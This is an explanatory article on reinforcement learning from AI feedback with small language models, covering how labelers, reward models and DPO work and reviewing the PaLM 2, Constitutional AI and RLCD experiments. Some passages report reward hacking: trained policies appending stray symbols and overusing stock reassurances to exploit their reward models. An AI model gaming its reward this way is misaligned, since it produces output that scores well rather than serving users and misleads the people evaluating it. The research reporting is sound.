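# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback with small language models, and why it can perform poorly

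## What RLAIF is and which models in it can be small

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the judgments of another. The judging model, called the labeler, reads a prompt with two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these judgments and use them to train a second model, called the policy, to write more answers of the sort the labeler picks. The method is the same as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that a model judges the answers instead of people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

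Some published experiments with RLAIF report gains as large as those from human feedback, while others report little or no gain. The weak results often involve models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But RLAIF uses several models, which can differ in size. In a paper on "RLAIF with a 7B model", the 7B model may have been the judge, or only the model being trained.

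### From predicting text to following preferences

A base model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because text on the internet contains both patterns. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The examples can come from people or from another model, called the demonstrator.

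*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes two limits of imitation. Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness no single answer is correct. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the next stage collects comparisons.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), for example, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, to summarize Reddit posts. One post is by someone whose girlfriend lives in another country and has not yet started college. The writer fears that she will fall in love with someone else. This post is the prompt, $x$.

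The labeler compares two candidate summaries, $y_1$ and $y_2$. In the standard pipeline the SFT model writes both, but Lee and colleagues took theirs from an existing OpenAI dataset. The first summary attributes the writer's insecurity to the girlfriend's "lack of college graduation". The second is accurate and also mentions the fear of a rival. The labeler receives the post, both summaries and a description of a good summary, writes out its reasoning, and then assigns probabilities to "1" and "2". Here it chose the second summary, but its reasoning misread the first as saying that the girlfriend graduated. The training data omit the reasoning and record the choice as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

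The pair now helps to train a reward model, which reads a prompt with one answer and returns a single score. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by swapping the last layer, which predicts tokens, for a layer that outputs one number. In LLaMA 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, the internal summary of prompt and answer is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe takes a weighted sum of such a list. To connect scores with choices, the pipeline borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of $y_w$ beating $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores, $\Delta=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$. Training then minimizes this loss:

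$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores the better summary of the post at 1.0 and the worse one at 0.2. The gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 that the better summary is preferred, and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.17, and training would raise the better summary's score relative to the worse one's.

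An AI labeler can give the probability that each response is better, while a single human click records only a choice. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on these probabilities, called "soft" labels. With a label of 60 to 40, the loss is lowest when the reward model's scores for the two responses differ by about 0.4; with 95 to 5, by about 2.9. An uncertain label therefore trains the reward model to score the two responses similarly, which is appropriate only if they really are close in quality.

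A label also doesn't explain why one answer was preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma", and the preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a caution that political positions change. The preferred answer is more accurate, longer and more polite, and the reward model cannot determine from this pair alone which of these differences mattered. It can learn that only from many pairs, and only if the labeler does not confuse these qualities itself.

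For the reinforcement learning stage, developers need prompts but no further labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a fresh summary of the girlfriend post, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in summaries that scored better than expected and lowers it for the others. The objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is:

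$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after prompt $x$. The formula uses only prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. The frozen starting model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that starting model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a 40-token summary loses half a point of reward if each token is 28 percent more likely than it was under the starting model.

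The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on answers from a limited range of models, and its scores are reliable only for similar text. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well, which is called reward hacking. Lee and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, in a variant of the formula that also multiplies the reward by $1-\beta$. Their trained policies still often ended summaries with stray periods and spaces. They suspected reward hacking and removed these symbols before showing the summaries to people.

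In a second post, a teenager has bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, and their mother is furious. The SFT model's summary mentions a gaming PC and an angry mother who wants it returned. The RLAIF policy's summary adds the price, the family's shared card and the mother's fear of being cheated. It is much more detailed, but it gives the price of the PC as 7,000 kroner, which includes the monitor.

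### Skipping the reward model

Reinforcement learning of this kind is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which many groups with small budgets now use. They started from a known result: for any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

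where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What is left is a loss on the policy itself:

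$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the same as before. When training begins, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training on the girlfriend post makes the accurate summary more likely, relative to the starting model, and the muddled one less likely. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the label get the most weight. Strictly speaking, DPO does not use reinforcement learning, but much of the literature calls it RLAIF whenever a model supplied the labels.

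### Where RLAIF came from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) introduced the name RLAIF. It describes work at the AI company Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to train an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why, without using any human labels of harm. They replaced those labels with 16 written principles, which they called the "constitution".

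Training had two stages. In the supervised stage, a model that was already helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized its own answers using a principle, and rewrote them. The group then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a base model, received one of the principles and a multiple-choice question with the two answers as options (A) and (B). The probabilities it assigned to the options became the label. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

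This first version of RLAIF combined AI and human feedback. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied more than two fifths of the data. The helpful model used as the starting point had also been trained with human feedback. When training ran too long, the policy learned to exploit the reward model and began to answer most of the provocative prompts with stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

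Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels alone could replace human labels on the same task, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of the SFT model 71 percent of the time, against 73 percent for a policy trained on human labels, a difference within statistical noise. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and raters tend to prefer longer ones. After a correction for length, the figures fell to 59 and 61 percent, so the two policies still performed about equally well. But the labeler was PaLM 2 L, a far larger model than the one being trained.

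### Five jobs, and who does them

A full pipeline has up to five jobs: writing the example answers for SFT, writing the pairs of answers, labeling those pairs, scoring answers with a reward model, and being the policy. The mathematics doesn't require the models doing these jobs to be the same size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI trained the InstructGPT policies, which had up to 175 billion parameters, with 6-billion-parameter reward models. The smaller reward models saved a lot of computing, and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

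| Work | Example answers | Labeler | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | people | people | 6B | up to 175B |
| Bai and colleagues | a helpful model, revising its own answers | people for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | one, trained on both sets | up to 52B |
| Lee and colleagues, main summarization test | people | PaLM 2 L | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS |
| Lee and colleagues, same-size test | people | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS |

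The two answers in a preference pair can come from different models. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 or Claude label pairs with one answer from the policy and one from the demonstrator, the model that wrote the demonstrations, because this produced better models than using two answers from the policy. Some of the policies were 7B models, and they were trained with DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model.

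When a small model labels for itself, no outside source of quality enters the pipeline after SFT, so any gain has to come from the instructions in the labeling prompt or from the model being better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. The labeler and the policy can also be different versions of the same model. In Lee and colleagues' same-size test, the labeler was a version of PaLM 2 XS trained for general instruction-following, while the policy started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. The labeler and the starting policy were the same checkpoint only in a test on helpful dialogue. Google has never published a parameter count for PaLM 2 XS, so these results can't be treated as results for a 7B model.

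In some setups, a large model labels answers for a small one. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, the transfer of a strong model's abilities to a weaker one. Success in this setup is evidence that a small model can learn from good labels, but not that it can produce them. If the run fails, a weak labeler is probably not the cause. Sharma and colleagues also question whether AI comparisons are worth their cost. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a language model has to read two answers to compare them, which can cost more than having it write a good answer for the small model to imitate.

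The remaining arrangement, a small model labeling for a larger one, is attractive because judging would take little compute relative to training. Bai and colleagues gave a reason for doubt when they made their hopes for AI supervision conditional on the supervisor's abilities keeping pace with those of the model it supervises. InstructGPT's 6B reward model doesn't remove this doubt, because it only had to extend people's judgments to new answers, while a 7B labeler has to make the judgments itself.

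### What 7B means in memory and money

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes in the usual format of two bytes per parameter, and about 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. A single good consumer graphics card can run it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 52 billion parameters takes up 104 gigabytes and one with 175 billion takes up 350, which requires several data-center processors.

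Training a model takes more memory than running it. With the usual optimizer, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, or 112 gigabytes for a 7B model. Reinforcement learning typically trains two models, the policy and a value model that predicts the expected score, and keeps two more in memory, the reward model and the frozen starting model. If all four are 7B models, they need roughly 250 gigabytes before any text is processed. DPO needs about half as much, and methods that train only a small add-on to the model need far less. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) notes that replacing human annotators with a model does not reduce this memory requirement.

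RLAIF reduces the cost of labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, labeling a pair of Reddit summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4, including a second query with the order reversed, and $0.67 with a human. At those rates, a set as large as the AI-labeled one in Constitutional AI would cost about $11,000 to label with GPT-4 and $122,000 with humans. AI labels also have different errors. The synthetic-data chapter of Lambert's textbook, published by Manning, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but not bias.

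Even when a large model's label costs six cents, there are reasons to use a 7B labeler. One is volume, because some versions of RLAIF have a model score every answer the policy writes during training. Lee and colleagues chose PaLM 2 XS for that job to save compute. A small model can also run on local hardware, which suits hospitals or firms that can't send their text elsewhere. Other organizations may not want to train on data from a competitor's model. Toyota Research Institute, where half of Sharma's team works, uses no data from OpenAI or Anthropic internally. A more ambitious hope is that a small model could improve without a stronger one to learn from.

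In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that AI-generated data opened the field to people who could not afford human data, but that it only worked in this kind of training once GPT-4-class models arrived. His claim covers AI-written answers as well as labels, and the threshold he describes is a level of ability rather than a parameter count. The 7B models of 2023 were well below that level, but his claim leaves open whether a later model of the same size could reach it.

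## How a model labels a preference pair, and how size affects its accuracy

A labeler needs no special training. Lee and colleagues used versions of PaLM 2 that could follow general instructions, and put everything specific to the task in the prompt. The prompt opens with an instruction called the preamble. The short preamble tells the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and should output 1 or 2. The detailed preamble first explains what makes a summary coherent, accurate and complete, as a manual for human annotators would. The prompt may then include a few worked examples. It ends with the post, the two summaries and the words "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural next token is 1 or 2.

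At that point the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers look up the logarithms of two of them, $\ell_1$ for the token "1" and $\ell_2$ for the token "2", and rescale them with a softmax so that they add up to 1:

$$P(1)=\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}},\qquad P(2)=1-P(1)$$

Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.30 and "2" a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens such as line breaks and words. The softmax covers only the two digits, so it returns 0.60 and 0.40. It would return the same label if the digits had probabilities of only 0.03 and 0.02, which would suggest that the model was barely following the instruction to output a digit. That is a bigger risk with a weak labeler, and the finished label doesn't show whether it has happened.

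The probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 form a soft label, which trains the reward model toward a score gap of about 0.4. A hard label rounds them to 1 and 0, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, without limit. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels when their feedback model answered directly. They suspected this was because its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that choices given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70 percent of the time. They found that their 52B labeler's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, but this doesn't establish whether a 7B labeler's are too.

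### Letting the labeler reason first

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Lee and colleagues first replace the ending of the prompt with a request to discuss both summaries and explain which is better. The model writes a rationale, which averaged 61 tokens for the Reddit posts. The researchers then paste the rationale into the prompt, add "Preferred Summary=" and read the two probabilities as before.

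The rationale usually names a winner, which turns the soft label into a nearly hard one. Once the text above the answer line contains "Summary 2 is better", the token "2" gets a probability close to 1, even if the case was doubtful. Bai and colleagues had this problem and used a crude fix, forcing all probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent. A range of 20 to 80 percent helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without any limit, the trained policies gave more extreme responses. With the narrow range, no label pushes the reward model towards a score gap of more than 0.4, however confident the reasoning.

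### Asking in both orders

The order of the answers also affects a language model's labels. To counter this position bias, Lee and colleagues query the labeler twice, swapping the answers the second time, and average the results.

Suppose the labeler gives answer A a probability of 0.35 when A comes first and 0.75 when A comes second. It picks the second answer both times, because B gets 0.65 when A comes first. Half the difference between A's two probabilities, 0.20, measures the labeler's bias toward the second position. A's average probability is (0.35 + 0.75)/2 = 0.55, so the labeler's preference for A itself is only 0.05 above an even 0.5.

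A single query would have produced a fairly confident win for B or an even more confident win for A, depending on the order of the answers. The averaged label trains the reward model toward a score gap of just 0.2 in A's favor, compared with 1.1 for the second query alone. Averaging thus replaces a confident label that has no good basis with a cautious one. It also prevents a more systematic error when each pair compares answers from two different models, since a model whose answers always appeared in the favored position would gain an advantage.

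Averaging the results from both orders can't fully recover the labeler's preference, though. A labeler might give A a probability of 0.73 on content alone, but multiply the odds of whichever answer comes second by 55. A then gets 0.05 in first position and 0.99 in second, and the average is 0.52. The label still favors A, but only slightly. When a labeler has a strong position bias, a label near 0.5 may mean that the answers are equally good or that the bias hid the difference.

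*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which studies whether models favor their own answers, still queries its judge models with the two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. The models range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### What the three sizes of PaLM 2 scored

Lee and colleagues ran this procedure on Reddit summaries with three sizes of PaLM 2, using the detailed preamble and a written rationale. Smaller models agreed less often with human labels, and position bias was much stronger in the smallest model.

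| Labeler | Label agreement | Same position picked in both orders | Favored position in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | first (94% of them) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | second (99%) |

Without published parameter counts, the table gives only a ranking by size. It also covers a single model family and a single task.

The test pairs were easier than average. Human annotators had rated each pair on a nine-point scale, and Lee and colleagues kept only those rated 1, 2, 8 or 9, where the annotator was confident. After random sampling, this left 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. They cite an earlier estimate that human annotators agree with each other on 73 to 77 percent of pairs in this dataset. That estimate is for the dataset in general, and people would presumably agree more often on pairs where one of them felt sure, so PaLM 2 L's 78.0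 percent does not show that it labels as well as a person. PaLM 2 XS's 62.7 percent is a weak result on these easier pairs, though it is still well above chance, which some 7B reward models of the same year were not.

Lee and colleagues name position bias as one possible cause of the gap between PaLM 2 L and XS, alongside lower general ability, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. The agreement score rounds the averaged label, so a 0.55 for A counts as a full vote for A. If these rounded votes are no better than coin flips wherever the labeler picked the same position twice, XS would have got 28 of its 62.7 points by chance, on 56 percent of the pairs. The other 34.7 points would come from the 44 percent of pairs where it picked the same response both times, so it would have agreed with people on 79 percent of those. The same calculation gives 84 percent for L.

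On that assumption, most of the 15-point gap comes from the number of pairs whose verdict depended on the order, and much less from poor judgment on the rest. The assumption may be too favorable to the small model. If its votes on the order-sensitive pairs were right 55 percent of the time, its agreement on the others drops to about 73 percent, against 83 for L. The pairs on which a weak labeler gives the same verdict in both orders are probably also the easiest. Still, the estimate suggests a simple remedy: discard every pair whose verdict changes with the order. With PaLM 2 XS, that would remove more than half the data.

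### Which prompts helped

Lee and colleagues also compared prompts, and their results are often taken as general advice. They measured them on PaLM 2 L.

For summaries, the short preamble gave 76.1 percent agreement. The detailed preamble raised this to 77.4 percent, and adding a written rationale raised it to 78.0 percent. For helpful dialogue, the best prompt was the short preamble with a rationale, at 69.1 percent, compared with 67.8 percent without the rationale. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the ranking of the better prompts is uncertain.

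Worked examples mostly lowered agreement. With eight of them, agreement on summaries fell from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. To check whether they had chosen bad examples, the researchers ran ten trials with the short preamble and one randomly selected example. The best trial reached 76.1 percent, the same as with no example. Examples helped only for harmlessness, where two of them raised agreement from 69.4 to 72.1 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model already understood summarization and helpfulness well enough that the examples were a distraction.

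Self-consistency, in which the model writes several rationales with some randomness and the researchers average the resulting probabilities, also failed to improve agreement. With 16 rationales per query, agreement was 76.2 percent at the lowest level of randomness and 72.8 percent at the highest, compared with 78.0 percent for a single rationale without randomness. For a post about adopted kittens with a parasite, the model wrote in its more random rationale that the second summary named the disease, when only the first did. Bai and colleagues found a small gain from averaging five rationales on their test, so the technique's effect may depend on the task or the model.

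These results may not hold for a small labeler. If examples distracted PaLM 2 L because it already knew the task, a model that doesn't know the task might benefit from them. Bai and colleagues usually used a base model for feedback, and they put examples before every labeling question. A rationale could make a small model more or less accurate, since it helps only if the reasoning is sound. In its rationale for the long-distance girlfriend example, even PaLM 2 L misread one of the summaries.

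### Accuracy against size in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues had tested the effect of size a year earlier, before they trained anything on AI labels. They used 438 comparisons, each a conversation with two possible replies. Researchers at Anthropic had written 221 of these for an earlier paper and ranked the replies by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By then, models could pick the better reply in well over 90 percent of those 221, so the group wrote 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms. In some of the new ones, the better reply is harmless and helpful, while the worse one only evades the question.

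"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" plots accuracy against model size for two kinds of judge. The first is a preference model (the paper's term for a reward model) trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. The second is a language model without that training, which answers each comparison as a multiple-choice question. The language models became more accurate with size. The preference models remained more accurate, but the trend suggested that language models larger than 52B parameters would be competitive with them.

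In these experiments, chain-of-thought prompting significantly improved the larger models' accuracy. The strong labelers gained most from it, even though it is the obvious thing to try with a small, weak labeler.

A second test used 254 real conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke an AI assistant. The models had to decide whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically. Worked examples and written reasoning both improved the results here. The researchers noted that the human side of these conversations was usually harmful, which may have confused small models in particular, because they could easily judge the person instead of the assistant.

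Both tests measure agreement with clear human judgments. For the first, the authors wrote and ranked the comparisons themselves, and for the second, they kept only conversations that two people had given the same extreme score. As with PaLM 2, accuracy is probably lower on the less clear-cut pairs in a real training set. The models are also from 2022, when a 52B model was much weaker than one of that size would be today.

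### Prompted small judges in 2025 and 2026

A model labels preference pairs for training the same way it judges them for evaluation, so benchmarks for AI judges show how well current small models could label. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison, with about 541,000 judgments collected from 21 prompted models in March and April 2026. The smallest model was Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, released in April 2025.

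They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers with expert human preferences. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. JudgeBench is a harder test, built by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions in science, logic, mathematics and programming several times each, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and made 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, style does little to show which is right, and the judge has to find the error.

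| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 82.9% | 64.5% | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 80.9% | 83.1% | 67.6% | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 89.2% | 66.4% | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% | 0.004 |
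| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0.038 |

MT-Bench hardly separates judges. Qwen 3 8B scores within four points of the leading models on it, a much smaller gap than the 15 points between PaLM 2 XS and PaLM 2 L on summaries, but this doesn't show that small labelers have nearly caught up. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model from March 2026, scored lower than Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench but higher on the other two benchmarks. When people judge by overall impression, they disagree among themselves, which limits how much higher a better judge can score.

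On RewardBench, Qwen 3 8B makes three to four times as many errors as the two frontier models. On JudgeBench, it has the lowest accuracy of all 21 judges, 14.5 points above chance, while the best models are close to perfect. With 350 pairs, the margin of error is about five points, which is too large to separate Qwen from GPT-4o and the 70B Llama model. All three are about 30 points behind the frontier models. Norman and colleagues also counted one verdict per pair on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that always picks the same position scores zero. Their method would probably lower Qwen 3 8B's score more than the other judges' scores.

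The JudgeBench scores are probably weak because a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Tan and colleagues designed the test around this idea, and in 2024 they found that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on pairs made from its own mistakes. Frontier models have since learned to solve such problems, but an 8B model from 2025 mostly has not. A developer could therefore reasonably use a current 8B model to compare the tone or clarity of answers, but would get many wrong labels on mathematics and code.

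Newer models still have position bias. Norman and colleagues had 21 models judge pairs of answers in both orders, and measured the bias as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the largest value, 0.192, which means that one position won roughly 69 percent of the time. By the same measure, the figures for PaLM 2 work out at about 0.27 for XS and 0.08 for L, though on a different task. Norman and colleagues conclude that small and cheap models have the most position bias, but in their own results GPT-5.4-mini had a lower value (0.013) than the full GPT-5.4 (0.083). Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when they repeated the same queries, with a reliability above 0.95, so its bias can be detected only by swapping the answers.

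Slightly older small models look worse. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with twelve judges, scores position bias so that a positive number means a preference for the first answer. The average was +0.14, but Llama-3.1-8B scored +0.30 and Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.48, the largest of all. The benchmark classes both, along with the small model Phi-4-mini, as low-validity judges and excludes them from one analysis. These models favor the first answer, whereas PaLM 2 XS nearly always favored the second, so no fixed correction would work for every small labeler. This is a good reason to keep querying in both orders.

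Answer length is a smaller worry, although the evidence conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their models, including Qwen 3 8B. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges picked the longer answer in 64.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 60.2 percent for people.

Small judges may also favor their own writing more. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' verdicts on their own answers with more reliable reference verdicts, and found that larger models favored themselves less. The effect on training depends on which model wrote each answer. If the policy wrote both answers and a copy of it labels them, this bias gives neither an advantage. Sharma and colleagues used pairs with one answer from the policy and one from a stronger demonstrator. A small policy model that labeled such pairs itself would tend to favor its own, weaker answer.

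Training a small model to judge answers doesn't reliably remove position bias. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that the order of the answers accounted for a gap in accuracy of 8 to 24 percent in general-purpose models and 10 to 45 percent in models fine-tuned as judges. Reward models had no such gap because they score each answer separately.

However, training can greatly improve accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Six of the 21 top scorers listed in the paper are language models used as judges. Two of these have at least 70 billion parameters, and the other four are commercial models from Google and Anthropic. The best of those four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.5 percent. A reward model built from Llama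 3.1 8B and trained on preference data came first, with 84.1 percent.

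## The 2023 experiments in which 7B labelers failed

The claim that RLAIF works badly with 7B models rests largely on one paper, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024). *RLCD* proposed a way to make preference pairs without a labeler and compared it with ordinary RLAIF. Yang and colleagues had to build their own version of RLAIF because Anthropic had not released its code or models. When a 7B model supplied the training data, their new method won by a wide margin, and they wrote that RLAIF "performs very poorly" at that size.

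### One policy, two sources of data

Every policy and reward model started as base LLaMA-7B. The two sets of runs differed only in the model that produced the preference pairs, which was base LLaMA-7B in one set and base LLaMA-30B in the other. In the RLAIF runs, this model wrote both answers in each pair and then labeled them. The 30B runs therefore used different answers as well as different labels, so the gap between the two sets is not purely an effect of the labeler's size.

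The labeling prompt used the multiple-choice format of Constitutional AI, with one of Anthropic's 16 scoring instructions per pair of responses and no worked examples. Yang and colleagues describe querying the labeler once per pair, with the responses in only one order.

The experiments used three tasks. For harmlessness, the policy had to continue conversations in which a person often asks for something offensive or illegal. For helpfulness, it had to give information or advice. Each of these two tasks used slightly more than 40,000 conversations from Anthropic. The third task was to write a story outline from a short premise, using 40,000 premises from the internet.

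In one harmlessness conversation, a person wants to ruin someone's reputation with a false accusation. LLaMA-7B's first answer suggested making the accusation in a tweet, and its second suggested a vaguer accusation. Neither answer is meaningfully less harmful, but the labeler gave the first a probability of 0.422 and the second 0.577. Used as a soft label, these probabilities train the reward model to score the second answer about 0.3 higher. The difference between the two probabilities was at the 60th percentile for LLaMA-7B, so most of its labels expressed an even weaker preference.

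Yang and colleagues blame this on the way RLAIF produces its pairs. Both answers come from the same model and the same prompt, so they are often close in quality, and a noisy labeler can't reliably pick the better one.

### How RLCD avoids the labeler

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) generates the two answers from opposed prompts. Each prompt gives the base model the conversation as a script, in which the next line begins with "Assistant:", and RLCD inserts a short description before the colon. On the helpfulness task, the positive prompt has "(giving a helpful response)" and the negative prompt has "(giving an unhelpful response)". Earlier assistant lines get the opposite description, which increases the contrast.

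The answer from the positive prompt is labeled as preferred without a model comparing the two. The rest of the pipeline is the same as in RLAIF. The descriptions in the two prompts should be worded as similarly as possible, because any difference besides the intended one could also show up in the answers, and the reward model would learn to reward it.

In the conversation about the false accusation, the positive prompt produced a warning that the plan was a bad idea and could have serious consequences, while the negative prompt produced "By all means, please do". RLCD labeled the warning as better, which is clearly right, but the method also makes mistakes. When someone asked for more ideas about chips for nachos, the positive prompt produced "What is your purpose?" and the negative prompt produced a suggestion of nacho chips. RLCD labeled "What is your purpose?" as better.

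### Results with 7B and 30B data

Yang and colleagues compared the trained policies in pairs, with GPT-4 judging 1,000 examples per comparison and human annotators judging 200. The annotators used an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted into two scores that add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

| Quality judged | GPT-4 prefers RLCD, 7B data | Human scores, RLCD and RLAIF, 7B data | GPT-4 prefers RLCD, 30B data | Human scores, RLCD and RLAIF, 30B data |
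|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, on harmlessness prompts | 84.8% | 5.62 and 3.38 | 60.3% | 4.71 and 4.29 |
| Helpfulness, on harmlessness prompts | 71.0% | 4.64 and 4.36 | 55.3% | 4.50 and 4.50 |
| Helpfulness, on helpfulness prompts | 85.4% | 5.88 and 3.12 | 47.8% | 4.51 and 4.49 |
| Outline quality | 78.5% | 5.97 and 3.03 | 35.9% | 4.76 and 4.24 |

With 7B data, human annotators and GPT-4 both rated RLCD far higher on three of the four measures. With 30B data, the annotators saw little difference between the methods. GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines by almost two to one, but it agreed with the annotators on only 59 percent of the outlines that both judged.

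RLAIF's relative gain on outlines at 30B also comes partly from a decline in RLCD. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's outlines to the untrained model's 76.0 percent of the time when the 7B model generated the training data, but only 55.7 percent of the time when the 30B model did. Yang and colleagues used the same opposed prompts for both models, and suggest that a larger model may need gentler ones.

### Did RLAIF improve the 7B model at all?

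Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with both RLAIF and the untrained model, but never compared those two directly. With 7B data, RLCD beat both by similar margins. On harmlessness, its odds of winning were 4.8 to 1 against the untrained model and 5.6 to 1 against RLAIF. If the Bradley–Terry formula also describes GPT-4's judgments of these policies, dividing the first figure by the second gives RLAIF odds of 0.86 to 1 against the untrained model, or a win rate of 46 percent.

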